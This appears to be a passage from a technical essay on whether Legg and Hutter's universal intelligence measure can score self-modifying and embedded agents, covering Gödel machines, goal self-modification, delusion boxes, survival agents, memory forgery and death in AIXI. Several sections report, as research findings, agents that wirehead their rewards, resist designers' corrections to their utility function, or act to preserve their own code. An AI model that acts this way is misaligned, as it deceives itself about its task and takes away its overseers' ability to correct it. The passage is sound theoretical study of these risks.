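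The choice of boundary matters even for ordinary systems. Many programs process raw data before they learn from it, and *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) notes that this step can be counted as part of either the agent or the environment. The program may behave identically either way, but the best achievable value of each action will generally differ. Similarly, when an AI model keeps notes in a file and reads them before each decision, editing the file is an action on the environment if the agent is only the model, but self-modification if the agent includes the file.

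Lewandowski and colleagues give a precise condition under which an agent inside a world can be treated as separate from its environment. They consider worlds such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An embedded agent is a finite patch of cells divided into input, output and internal memory. They prove that if the input cells are the only outside influence on the memory over some number of steps, the patch is equivalent to a policy with memory that acts on an environment it can partly observe. Being inside the world therefore doesn't by itself prevent a system from having a policy.

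In the Game of Life, one can always meet this condition by counting every cell that touches the memory as an input. But the inputs then include more than sensor readings. Anything that strikes the machine, such as an anvil, counts as a percept, and the way the machine breaks counts as part of its policy.

### What the separation makes possible

The framing of agent and environment as separate has lasted because it is useful. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) defines the two so that any agent can interact with any environment that has the same interface, meaning the same sets of actions and observations. This compatibility lets Legg and Hutter rank a random program, a chess computer and a person at a keyboard on one scale.

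If environments could read code, such comparisons would be harder to interpret. Orseau and Ring observe that for every agent, some environment would always give that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent could then do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run. A low score might mean only that many environments penalize the agent's code, whatever the agent does.

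The separation also lets people prove theorems. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) lists several about AIXI. AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. It learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it avoids. In some computable environments, it never learns to act optimally. Wyeth and Hutter tried one of the most direct ways to remove the separation, which is to have AIXI predict its own actions along with its percepts. They found it so hard to establish anything about the resulting agent that they consider Hutter's original choice justified. That difficulty is a good reason to study separated agents first, but it doesn't show that a self-improving system is separate from its environment.

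### The objection in four steps

The case against using Υ in the argument for an intelligence explosion can now take a definite form. None of these works states the whole of it, so the following is a reconstruction from pieces in the literature:

1. Υ scores only policies that the environment cannot alter.
2. A self-improving system's code lies within reach of its own actions and of the world.
3. So Υ gives such a system no value, or a wrong one.
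4. The self-improvement premise needs a correct value at every step.

If all of this is right, Υ cannot be the measure in that premise. Step 1 follows from the definition of Υ, and Wyeth and Hutter say much the same about AIXI's policy. Step 2 draws on Demski and Garrabrant's point that an agent made of parts can change its parts. Step 4 comes from Chalmers's deduction, which compares each system with the one that created it. The objection is only about scoring, not about whether AIXI could understand an anvil, although an agent that can't represent its own code may well be bad at improving it.

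Step 3 is the most open to doubt. The computer that received an update earned 0.967, so the scores of both P0 and P1 would be wrong for it. A third policy, which outputs 0 for 20 cycles and then repeats the observation, does score 0.967. P0 does not determine this policy, because it depends on what the programmer decided to do. But step 2 also covers a program that changes itself. If P0 contained an instruction to replace itself with P1 after 20 cycles, its original code would determine all 100 answers, and Υ might have a correct value for it.

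## Programs that rewrite themselves, described as one policy

Suppose a program can rewrite its own code. The original code and the first percept determine its first action and any change it makes to itself. The resulting code and the second percept determine the second action and the next change, and so on. The history therefore determines which code the program is running at any point and what it will do next. A rule that gives an action for every history is a policy, so one policy describes the program and all its rewrites. If the program makes some choices at random, the policy gives a probability for each action. Legg and Hutter leave open how an agent chooses its actions, so Υ has a value for this policy as for any other.

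*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes an agent function, which gives an action for every sequence of percepts, from an agent program, which implements such a function on a particular machine. At each step, the machine takes the program, its internal state and the latest percept, and produces a new internal state and an action. The definition allows the internal state to contain code that the program runs later, so rewriting that code is a change of state.

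Ordinary learning works the same way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, follows a single policy even though it keeps revising its estimates of which action is best in each situation. In this respect it is like the learner in the coin game. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) applies the same reasoning to learners that switch between methods of learning, since such a learner still amounts to one procedure that depends on its history.

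In the toy case, a program called the rewriter runs as P0 for 20 cycles and then replaces its instruction "output 0" with "output the observation", which turns it into P1. It gives the same answers as the computer that a programmer updated after 20 cycles, so it gets the same score, 0.967.

A clock program that never changes its code can count the cycles, output 0 up to cycle 20 and repeat the observation after that. It gives the same answer as the rewriter in every possible history, so it has the same policy and also scores 0.967. A table that lists the right answers for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of observations, in about 10³⁰ rows, has the same policy and score too. The philosopher Ned Block used a giant table of this kind to argue that a machine could pass a test of behaviour without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care whether an agent's internal workings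 are clever or absurdly inefficient, as long as it performs well in a wide range of environments.

A rewrite can also depend on what the program observes. Suppose P0 turns itself into P1 the first time an answer earns no reward. In A this never happens, so the code never changes. In B the program almost certainly loses one reward, when it first observes a 1, and earns all the others. Its score is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.99 = 0.997. The code ends up different in A and B, but the single policy "output 0 until an answer earns no reward, then repeat the observation" describes both cases.

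Υ gives a correct value to a program that changes only through its own operation, contrary to step 3 of the objection, which said that Υ gives a self-improving system no value or a wrong one.

### One score for a whole life

The rewriter scores 0.967 both while it still answers 0 to everything and after it has become P1. Its policy included the rewrite from the start, so Υ can't go up when the rewrite happens. Likewise, a program that spent a year rewriting itself into a superintelligence would have a very high Υ on its first day, when it could do hardly anything.

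This is a problem for Chalmers's argument, which requires AIₙ₊₁ to have a higher value than AIₙ. If these are two stages of the same running program, Υ gives a single value for both. The objection therefore survives in a different form, because Υ has a correct value for the self-rewriting program as a whole but not a separate one for each stage.

Legg and Hutter discuss a closely related problem when they consider the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". They ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. Children learn quickly, but they make mistakes an adult would know to avoid. Legg and Hutter think the answer depends on the time scale. Someone who solves a hard problem immediately may have met it before, while someone with unlimited time may need little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might eventually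 work. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows.

They illustrate the choice of time scale with two agents. One quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles their totals are 90 and 36. The second agent overtakes the first after cycle 640, and by cycle 1,000 the totals are 900 and 936. The arithmetic is the same if the second agent spends those 80 cycles rewriting its code. In Υ, how much late success counts depends on how much reward is still available in each environment by then.

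A child who will become a capable adult therefore gets credit from birth for what the adult will do. This is a reasonable way to value a capacity to learn, but it doesn't answer the original question, because the child and the adult are stages of one agent with one policy.

### Two ways to score a later stage

The formula for Υ can also score an agent partway through its life. Orseau and Ring write this score as V(π, h), the expected reward of a policy π from the history h onwards. Υ is the score for the empty history. As the history grows, weight shifts towards the environments that fit it.

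Suppose the rewriter is in B and observes a 1 in the first cycle. A never shows a 1, so all the weight moves to B. The expected reward per remaining cycle drops from 0.967 to 0.904, because B is the environment where the program will make mistakes. The figure is 0.944 after 10 cycles, 0.994 after 19 cycles, and 1 after the rewrite. Nearly all of the rise comes before the rewrite, as the program gets through its weak cycles. For plain P0, whose code never changes, the figure drops from 0.833 to 0.5 when it first observes a 1. Expected future reward therefore responds to luck and the passage of time as well as to changes in the code.

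These figures are averages per remaining cycle, whereas Υ uses totals. Under Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward, the amount still available shrinks over time. In one of their examples, the agent earns 2⁻ᵏ in cycle k if its action differs from its previous one. After 20 cycles, even a perfect agent can earn only about a millionth of a unit more. To compare early and late stages, one would have to divide each total by the largest reward still available.

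Another approach is to test the later program as a new agent. The tester copies the program, starts the copy with an empty history, and scores it with the original weights. Legg and Hutter also suggest resetting an agent between environments in a practical test, but their reason is that it might otherwise learn the order of the environments. If the tester copies only the rewriter's code, a copy made before the rewrite scores 0.967 and a copy made afterwards scores 1. Chalmers's argument requires this sort of rise.

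The clock program shows a weakness of the fresh test. It behaves exactly like the rewriter, but its code never changes. It scores 0.967 at every stage if the tester sets the clock back to zero, but 1 from cycle 21 onwards if the tester copies the clock reading along with the code. The result therefore depends on how much of the program's memory the tester counts as part of the program, a choice that Υ does not require.

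Expected future reward and a fresh test can also differ on whether a change is an improvement. Suppose P1 starts in A, observes 20 zeros in a row and then turns itself into P0, perhaps to save memory. Given those observations, the chance that it is really in B is about one in two million, so the switch hardly changes its expected future reward. In a fresh test, however, its score falls from almost exactly 1 to 0.833, because it has specialised in its own surroundings. Expected future reward is the better measure of how well the program will do its present job. Chalmers's argument involves comparing the general ability of different systems, which requires a fresh test. But in a fresh test the later stage counts as a separate agent, so the result doesn't show a rise in the Υ of a single agent.

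### Why rewriting pays only under limits

AIXI would gain nothing by rewriting itself. If it could switch, after some possible history, to a program with a greater expected future reward, then the policy of acting as AIXI until that point and as the other program afterwards would have a higher Υ than AIXI's, and no such policy exists. P1 can't improve on itself in the toy case either, because it already earns every reward there.

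A faster version of AIXI would have no advantage either, since Υ counts cycles instead of seconds. Hutter leaves open whether the faster of two programs with identical behaviour is more intelligent. He does expect agents to improve themselves if they try to act like AIXI and fall short only because their computing resources are limited, since doing so would bring them more reward.

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave limits on time and memory out of their definition. They argue that if every real machine has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to include that limit, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. These are good reasons for a definition that compares finished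 agents, but they mean that the measure, Υ, does not include the time and memory that a rewrite could save.

Russell and Subramanian include the limits. In their terms, a perfectly rational agent has the best of all possible agent functions for a given set of environments. A bounded-optimal agent has the best of all the programs that a given machine can run. They write the second definition as

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**)

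where l ranges over the programs that machine M can run, and V is the expected utility of running l on M in the set of environments **E**.

They explain the difference with a tournament chess program on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory. A program that searched every line of play to the end would run out of time and lose. The memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of about 67 million programs. At least one of these must have the best expected results under tournament conditions, though nobody knows which.

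Another of their examples can show how a rewrite helps. A machine must choose an action before a deadline, which is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Its best procedure takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7, meaning its recommended action earns 0.7 on average. If the machine runs only this procedure, it finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected reward is 0.21. Suppose it rewrites the procedure to give the same recommendation in 3.5 seconds. It now finishes in time with probability 0.65, and its expected reward rises to 0.455.

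Orseau and Ring combine this idea with universal intelligence. Their agent may use at most t̃ computing steps per cycle and l̃ bits of memory, which must hold both its code and its working memory. In each cycle, the current program πₜ receives the latest observation o and outputs an action a together with the next program, πₜ₊₁. If it fails to do so within the limits, default values take their place. The value of πₜ after a history h is

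V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(a, πₜ₊₁ | o) Σ ρ(o′ | h, a) [γₜ u(h, a, o′) + V(πₜ₊₁, (h, a, o′))]

The first sum runs over pairs of an action and a next program, and the second runs over the next observations o′. The function ρ gives the probability of each observation, averaged over many environments. The function u gives each history a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of cycle t. The value of a program is its expected utility in this cycle plus the value of the next program. The best agent starts with the program that has the highest value for the empty history.

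Since the program receives only the latest observation, it has to write any information it must retain into the next program. Learning and self-modification are therefore the same operation in this model. The clock program also rewrites itself whenever it advances its clock, so a fresh test has to copy the clock reading along with the rest of the code. Finding the best initial program is uncomputable, but an ordinary computer can run that program within the limits.

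The score of that initial program still covers its whole lifetime, including every rewrite, so it does not rise when the program rewrites itself, even though resource limits can make rewriting useful.

### Rules for accepting a rewrite

A program that can change itself needs a rule for deciding which changes to make. The best-known formal rule belongs to the Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Gödel Machines* describes a program with two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect in the rest of its life.

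The machine searches for a rewrite together with a proof that carrying it out now has a higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. Once it finds both, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. The proof only has to establish which utility is higher, without calculating either. It may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to change it.

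The Gödel machine's rule relies on expected future reward, including any reward lost by making the change. In the toy case, suppose that before its first cycle, P0 finds a rewrite that would turn it into P1 but would lose it one cycle's reward. If it will run for n cycles, it can expect 5n/6 rewards as P0, or n − 1 if it rewrites itself, so the rewrite increases expected reward only if n is greater than 6. P1 would do better than P0 on a fresh test however little time was left.

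Schmidhuber proves that, if the machine's axioms are consistent, each accepted rewrite is "globally optimal" in the sense that making it now has higher utility than waiting for a better one. The machine accepts a rewrite only after proving that making it has higher utility than leaving the code alone. A machine that leaves its code alone can still find later rewrites, so this comparison already accounts for any larger improvement it might find by waiting. The guarantee is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial method of search. It doesn't mean that the machine becomes the best possible program, or that it ever finds a rewrite.

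The Gödel machine's main advantage over AIXItl is that it can rewrite its proof searcher, while AIXItl's is fixed. According to Schmidhuber, such fixed methods can be slower than necessary by factors that typically exceed 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and they can never remove the delay. The Gödel machine's main weakness is that it has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and there are special obstacles to proving things about its own future code.

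Developers of current AI agents rely on tests instead of proofs. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying language model stays the same. The agent proposes a new version of itself, which is tested on a fresh set of sample tasks. A rule accepts the new version if it improves enough on the tasks that the old version failed and changes little on the rest.

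Suppose the old version fails 20% of tasks, and the rule allows an average change of 0.02 on the other 80%, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the new version loses 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 overall, so it has to gain more than 0.08 on average on the failed tasks, plus a margin for measurement error. Cai and colleagues prove that, as long as the range of tasks stays the same, the guaranteed gains from successive versions add up with high probability. Their score rises from one version to the next, unlike Υ for a whole life.

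A rising score doesn't guarantee that the process can continue, though. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first update succeeds, raising G in Chalmers's notation, but leaves the agent with no chance of generating another acceptable update.

Wang and colleagues identify a related danger for agents that judge changes by limited data. In one of their examples, a program sorts data points into two classes with a polynomial, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever doing so increases its utility. If the degree can grow without limit, the program eventually has so many possible rules that it can't reliably pick out a good one from its data, even though each step may look like an improvement. They prove that the standard guarantee of learning, which applies to any distribution of data, still holds after self-modification only if there is a fixed bound on the complexity of all the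 rules the program could reach.

### Agents that can choose their future goals

A program that can rewrite all of its code can also change its goals. Everitt and colleagues model this in two ways. In the first model, each action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and the choice of a policy for the next cycle. In the second, the agent chooses its next utility function, which it then acts to maximise. Both models let the agent make any modification at any time, which exaggerates what a real system could do.

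How such an agent behaves depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three possibilities:

| Agent | Judges future events by | Expects future actions to come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or future policy | Gives itself a utility function that is always at its maximum |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Has no preference between modifying itself and not doing so |
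| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | Makes only changes that are harmless by its original utility function |

They illustrate the hedonistic agent with a chess player that sends its moves as text and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then, so making the replacement is its best possible action. Afterwards it has no reason to win at chess. A realistic agent would foresee that its later self would play badly, and would reject the change because it still judges the future by games won.

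In the toy case, suppose P1 is running in B and can turn itself into P0. An ignorant agent expects to keep answering as P1 whatever it does to its code, so it predicts full reward either way and might make the change by accident. A realistic agent predicts that P0 would earn only half the rewards.

The main theorem concerns realistic agents that can choose their future policies. If the initial policy is optimal by the realistic standard, then every later policy the agent adopts will choose actions that are equally good by the original utility function. The theorem assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on which modifications it has made. The result covers only the histories that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy may contain bad instructions for situations that should never arise.

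The theorem is reassuring about goals but has little bearing on improvement, because an agent whose first policy is already optimal, like AIXI, cannot gain expected utility by rewriting itself. The self-improvement premise is about systems that start well below the optimum. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows in advance what each modification will do, and they name relaxing this assumption as an important next step.

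Keeping the original goal can be a problem. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the agent to learn its goals gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues model only the changes an agent makes to itself. In the chess example, they leave out the possibility that the designer notices the changed utility function and restores the original.

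## Environments that can read, rewrite or destroy the agent

One policy can describe a program that rewrites itself, but only if nothing else writes to its code.

Environment C breaks that condition. Like A, it runs for 100 cycles, always shows a 0 and rewards action 0. But after cycle 20, C replaces any agent's code with "always output 1". A computer that starts with P0 is rewarded in each of the first 20 cycles and never again, so its average reward per cycle is 0.2. The standard formula gives an average of 1 because it uses P0's policy, which always outputs 0, for all 100 cycles.

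No policy describes this computer in both A and C. The two environments produce exactly the same history for 20 cycles, after which the computer outputs 0 in A and 1 in C, but a policy can't give two different outputs for the same history. For example, the policy "output 0 for 20 cycles, then output 1" earns 0.2 in C, as the computer does, but it also earns 0.2 in A, where the computer earns 1. The computer's output depends on who else can write to its code, which the history doesn't record. The computer that a programmer updated after 20 cycles had a policy only because the programmer made the same change in A and in B.

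One could instead describe the environment differently. Let C* be an ordinary environment that acts like C for 20 cycles and then gives no reward, whatever the agent does. Every program receives the same rewards in C* as in C, so Υ can represent this attack after all. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau similarly says that even in the standard framework, an agent can predict that an anvil will crush its body if its sensors and effectors count as part of the environment. He considers the framework quite safe as long as the skull never breaks and nothing such as heat or drugs affects the brain inside.

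C* works only because C's replacement ignores the old code. Suppose an otherwise similar environment instead changes every 0 in the program's text to a 1 after cycle 20. A programmer could write P0 as "output 0" or as "output the observation times 0", and both versions would follow the same policy. The edit turns the first into "output 1", which earns 0.2 overall. It turns the second into "output the observation times 1", which is P1 and keeps earning every reward. No ordinary environment could reward the two versions differently, because both would send it the same actions. Any measure that scores policies must therefore give them the same value. The effect of a software patch also usually depends on the code it modifies.

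### An offer to become a simpleton

Orseau and Ring examined what happens when the environment has access to the agent's code in two papers in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) gives the environment read-only access. The agent's code is a text that an infinitely fast device runs. In each cycle, the code outputs an ordinary action and the code for the next cycle, and the environment sees both.

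Even an environment that can only read the agent's code can give the agent a reason to change it. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the "Simpleton Gambit", in which a trusted scientist offers someone eternal happiness at the cost of becoming "as intelligent as a stone". In the formal version, the environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent turns itself into a program that always outputs 0. Otherwise it keeps giving the agent its usual average reward, r̄. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the offer is genuine. Accepting is worth at least p per cycle. Refusing is worth at most (1 − p) + p·r̄, even if every other possible environment gives full reward. The agent therefore accepts once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is 2/3 for an agent that usually averages 0.5, and about 0.91 for one that usually averages 0.9.

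This agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, but their theorem about such agents doesn't apply because it assumes that an agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. Here, the environment rewards the modification. Accepting it increases the agent's expected future reward, but the agent would score far lower in a fresh test.

The gambit also undermines a standard criterion of optimality, which compares a learning agent's choices with those of an agent that knows the true environment and has the same history. If the learner turns itself into a simpleton in the first cycle, the shared history makes the informed agent a simpleton too. Both then always output 0, so the learner counts as optimal. Orseau and Ring found no better criterion without problems, and they settle for an informal one that compares the learner with an informed agent that takes the same actions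 but keeps its code. By that standard, no reward-seeking agent can be optimal in every environment, because an agent that always refuses the offer does worse when the offer is genuine, and one that accepts does worse if the scientist lied.

### The delusion box and survival

The companion paper, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, begins with the delusion box, a device that sits between the environment and the agent's inputs and runs any program the agent sends it. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. A reward-seeking agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 in every cycle, and will do so once the probability it assigns to the box's existence exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), the same threshold as before.

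The box and the world behind it together form an ordinary environment, so the box alone doesn't violate the separation of agent and environment. In that environment, a policy that programs the box early on and then does nothing else scores nearly the maximum under Υ.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment write to the agent's code as well. In each cycle, the agent sends a program for the box, an action, and a proposed next version of its own code. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run. An agent whose box reports endless reward could now lose that reward if the environment changes its code.

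They define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in every cycle in which its code is still the original and 0 in every other cycle. They compare it with a reward-seeking agent in a simplified case where the environment can either leave the agent's code alone or replace it with a simpleton that makes the box report 0 forever. The reward-seeking agent knows exactly how its environment works and receives true information about the world alongside the false rewards. Its best plan is to have the box report 1. It then receives 1 whenever its original code is running and 0 otherwise, which matches the survival agent's utility. Since both agents also look equally far ahead, they behave identically.

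The result depends on the box, on there being only two possible programs, and on the agent already knowing its environment, so it doesn't show that every reward-seeking machine will try to survive. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to converge on the same behaviour, but they argue this informally and don't prove it. Where the result holds, the agent's total reward measures how long its code lasts and no longer indicates skill at the task the rewards were set up for.

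The two papers compare four kinds of agent with each other and with the survival agent:

| Agent | What it maximises | Simpleton Gambit | Delusion box | If the environment can also rewrite its code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Rewards received | Accepts | Uses it | Acts like the survival agent in the simplified case |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a fixed goal, preferably soon | Accepts for some goals | Uses it if that is quicker | May look for a safe place to use the box, or pursue the real goal |
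| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Unclear | Uses it to make its observations predictable | Must choose between watching for danger and predicting perfectly |
| Knowledge-seeking | Possible environments ruled out | Accepts if it can learn more no other way | Does not keep using it | Protects its code but goes on investigating |
| Survival | Cycles with its original code | Refuses | Probably avoids it | Stops exploring in some environments |

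The knowledge-seeking agent resists the box because it can't learn anything from observations that it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the most suitable for general AI. In the 2013 interview, however, Orseau says that their original version works only in deterministic environments, and that in others it might mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. He and two colleagues were then finishing a version without this defect. To keep agents from corrupting the source of their rewards, Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* instead uses systems that learn models of their own calculations of future value.

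### False memories

A policy takes the history as input, so it matters whether the agent's record of the history is accurate. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) considers an environment that can rewrite this record but not the agent's code. In each cycle, the agent receives what looks like a complete history and acts on it.

An agent can sometimes detect a forged record because it contains an action the agent would never have taken. The environment can avoid detection this way by letting the record grow unaltered for some number of cycles, deleting the second half of the new entries, changing the last remaining observation, and repeating the process. Every action in the record is still one the agent would have taken, however many times the process repeats.

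An agent with a reliable clock could tell that cycles were missing. Orseau and Ring argue that some environments could still deceive reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents endlessly. Such agents can settle into predictable behaviour, which lets the environment calculate what they would have done in a past that never happened. Orseau and Ring think an environment could deceive the knowledge-seeking agent only a finite number of times, but admit that their argument for this is incomplete.

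Memory changes also affect which agents can score highest. For example, an environment with two possible actions could record the agent's action in the second cycle and from then on reward only the other action. After every unrewarded cycle, it would reset the agent's memory to the same state. A deterministic agent always acts the same way in the same state, so it would never earn a reward. This includes AIXI, which has the highest possible Υ. An agent that chooses between the actions at random, with equal odds, would earn a reward about half the time. Under the standard formula, even a simple deterministic learner would soon switch actions and collect nearly every reward, because the formula assumes that the agent remembers its failures.

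An evaluator can still score these agents by treating each as a rule that maps the state of its memory to an action. Orseau and Ring give a formula for the expected utility of such a rule. The agent itself faces a harder problem. It doesn't know its past or how many cycles have gone by, so it has to judge which environments were likely to produce its present memory. Orseau and Ring propose a way to assign these probabilities, but suspect that no single correct way exists.

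### Why no agent can match all the others

Orseau and Ring observe in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that when environments can read an agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all of them. This is because, for any code c, one possible environment reads the agent's code at the start, then gives a reward of 0 forever if the code is c and 1 forever if it is anything else.

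Ordinary environments can be unfair too. One might withhold all future rewards from an agent that starts with action 0, and another from an agent that starts with action 1. No agent can avoid both traps, but each agent loses because of its own action. In the environment that reads code, the agent's actions make no difference. A tester could leave out the ordinary traps, but leaving out every environment that responds to code would restore the old measure, which cannot represent most rewrites.

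This means that no ranking of programs holds under all weights, because for any two programs, each beats the other in some environment. With only A and B, P1 ranks above P0 under any weights that count B at all. Now add an environment that gives full reward to every agent except P1, which gets none, and let w be the new environment's share of the total weight. P1 then scores 1 − w and P0 scores 0.833(1 − w) + w, so P0 ranks higher if w is more than 1/7.

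An environment that singles out one program may do little damage in practice, because it has to contain a description of that program. If the shortest description takes a million bits, the environment's weight is about 2 to the power of minus one million. An opposite environment, about equally complex, rewards only that program, and if the two have the same weight, their effects on the ranking cancel out. But a very simple environment could penalise a whole class of agents, such as all programs longer than 1,000 bits, and nothing guarantees that the weights balance. Chalmers's argument requires AIₙ₊₁ to rank above AIₙ. If environments can read code, anyone who claims that it does has to defend a particular set of weights, no matter how much better the later system is at everything else.

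### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, represent the agent's death with very little change to the standard model. Normally the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to 1. In AIXI's hypotheses they may add up to less, because some programs never produce another percept and no algorithm can identify all of these in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If the only possible percepts have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the agent dies with probability 0.1. The history then stops, and the policy has no further input to act on.

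They prove that every policy has the same value in such an environment as in one where a dead agent receives a reward of 0 forever. C* is an environment of the second type. If C's rewrite counts as certain death after cycle 20, P0 has the correct value of 0.2.

Most rewrites aren't fatal, though. When a programmer replaces P0 with P1 after 20 cycles in B, the computer earns 0.9 on average. Counting the replacement as P0's death would lower the value to 0.1, because it would leave out all of P1's rewards. Missing probability can represent the agent's end, but not the program that takes its place.

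On some reward scales, an agent scores lower after a ruinous rewrite than after death. Suppose C gives 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, instead of 1 and 0. The rewritten computer then averages −0.8, while a dead agent gets 0, the same as one that answers correctly in every cycle. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here the reward for death stays at 0 while all the others fall. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards can't be negative and some action has positive value, and seeks death if all rewards are negative. They suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent competent enough to destroy itself would do so instead of improving itself recursively. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

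Death also distorts what an agent can learn, because the agent never observes its own death. Suppose an agent gives even odds to two environments that are identical except that one kills it with probability 1% in each cycle. After surviving 500 cycles, it favours the safe environment by about 150 to 1, even if it is in the dangerous one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying tends to zero along the path it actually takes, whatever the true risk. By the same reasoning, a program that had survived many dangerous changes to its code would grow confident that the next one was safe, though an evaluator who knew the true risk could still score the program correctly.

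### Environments that simulate the agent

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, let an "extended" environment take the agent itself as an input, along with the history, so it can calculate what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Their measure, Υ_ext, uses the same formula as Υ but sums over these environments as well, with total rewards between −1 and 1.

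In one of their examples, a button appears in a quarter of the cycles. Pushing it gives a reward of 1, and not pushing it gives −1. In the other cycles, the environment determines whether the agent would push a button if there were one, and gives −1 if it would and 1 if it would not. Always pushing therefore averages −0.5 per cycle and never pushing averages 0.5, even though pushing gives the higher reward whenever a button appears. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 over 100,000 steps.

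Two agents that act identically in every ordinary environment can have different values of Υ_ext. Suppose one agent always takes action a, and another does too, except that it would take action b if the record showed that it had taken b in the first cycle. Neither agent ever starts with b, so the exception never affects the second agent's actions in an ordinary environment. But an extended environment can compute what an agent would do given that record, and reward only the agent without the exception.

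Alexander and colleagues use this in a modification they call the "reality check". The modified agent checks whether it would have taken the actions in the record, much like the test for forged memories, and if not, it repeats one fixed action forever. The modification changes nothing in ordinary environments, but in two extended versions of a pole-balancing task it significantly improved the results of both learning algorithms they tried. If a program made this change to itself, its performance in such extended environments would rise while its Υ stayed the same.

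Extended environments can represent some of the effects of a rewrite. In another example, the environment simulates a copy of the agent with half the learning rate and rewards the agent for acting as the copy would. Similarly, an environment could ignore the real agent's actions after cycle 20 and give the reward a modified copy would have earned. The total reward would then be correct for some rewrites, such as one that swaps actions 0 and 1. But the real agent would still be running its old code, so there would be no later version of it to score.

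The definition of Υ_ext also requires an environment to respond the same way to every program that implements the same agent. "Output 0" and "output the observation times 0" implement the same agent, so they get the same score, even though changing the 0 to a 1 would ruin the first and turn the second into P1. To give them different scores, a measure would have to score the code itself.

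## Measures that place the agent inside the environment

Space-time embedded intelligence, which Orseau and Ring published in 2012, assigns a score to the exact bits written into a computer at the start. The programs "output 0" and "output the observation times 0" can therefore have different scores, even though both output 0. The environment determines everything that happens to the bits afterwards, including how they run and who edits them. Orseau and Ring present their measure as the first formal measure of intelligence for agents that are fully part of their environment. They derive it from their measure for self-modifying agents with limited time and memory, in which each program outputs an action and the next program, by making two changes.

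### Two changes to the formula

The first change takes away the program's control over its next version. In each cycle, the current program πₜ still outputs an action and a candidate for the next program, π′. The environment then returns an observation and the program that will run next, πₜ₊₁. That program may be the candidate, an edited copy of it, or an unrelated one.

Once the environment can write anything into the agent's memory, separate actions and observations are unnecessary. A camera image arrives as a change in πₜ₊₁, and a command to a robot arm leaves as part of π′. Each cycle then consists of a proposal and a reply, both of which are programs:

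V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(π′) Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h, π′) [γₜ u(h, π′, πₜ₊₁) + V(πₜ₊₁, (h, π′, πₜ₊₁))]

Here h is the sequence of programs and proposals so far, ending with πₜ. The first sum is over proposals, and πₜ(π′) is the probability that the current program proposes π′. The second sum is over the programs that might run next, and ρ gives their probabilities.

In this version, an infinitely fast device outside the environment still works out what πₜ proposes. The second change removes the device. It replaces πₜ(π′) with the probability that the environment, running those bits on whatever hardware it contains, arrives at π′. Both probabilities now describe the environment, so one can multiply them together and treat the proposal and the reply as a single step:

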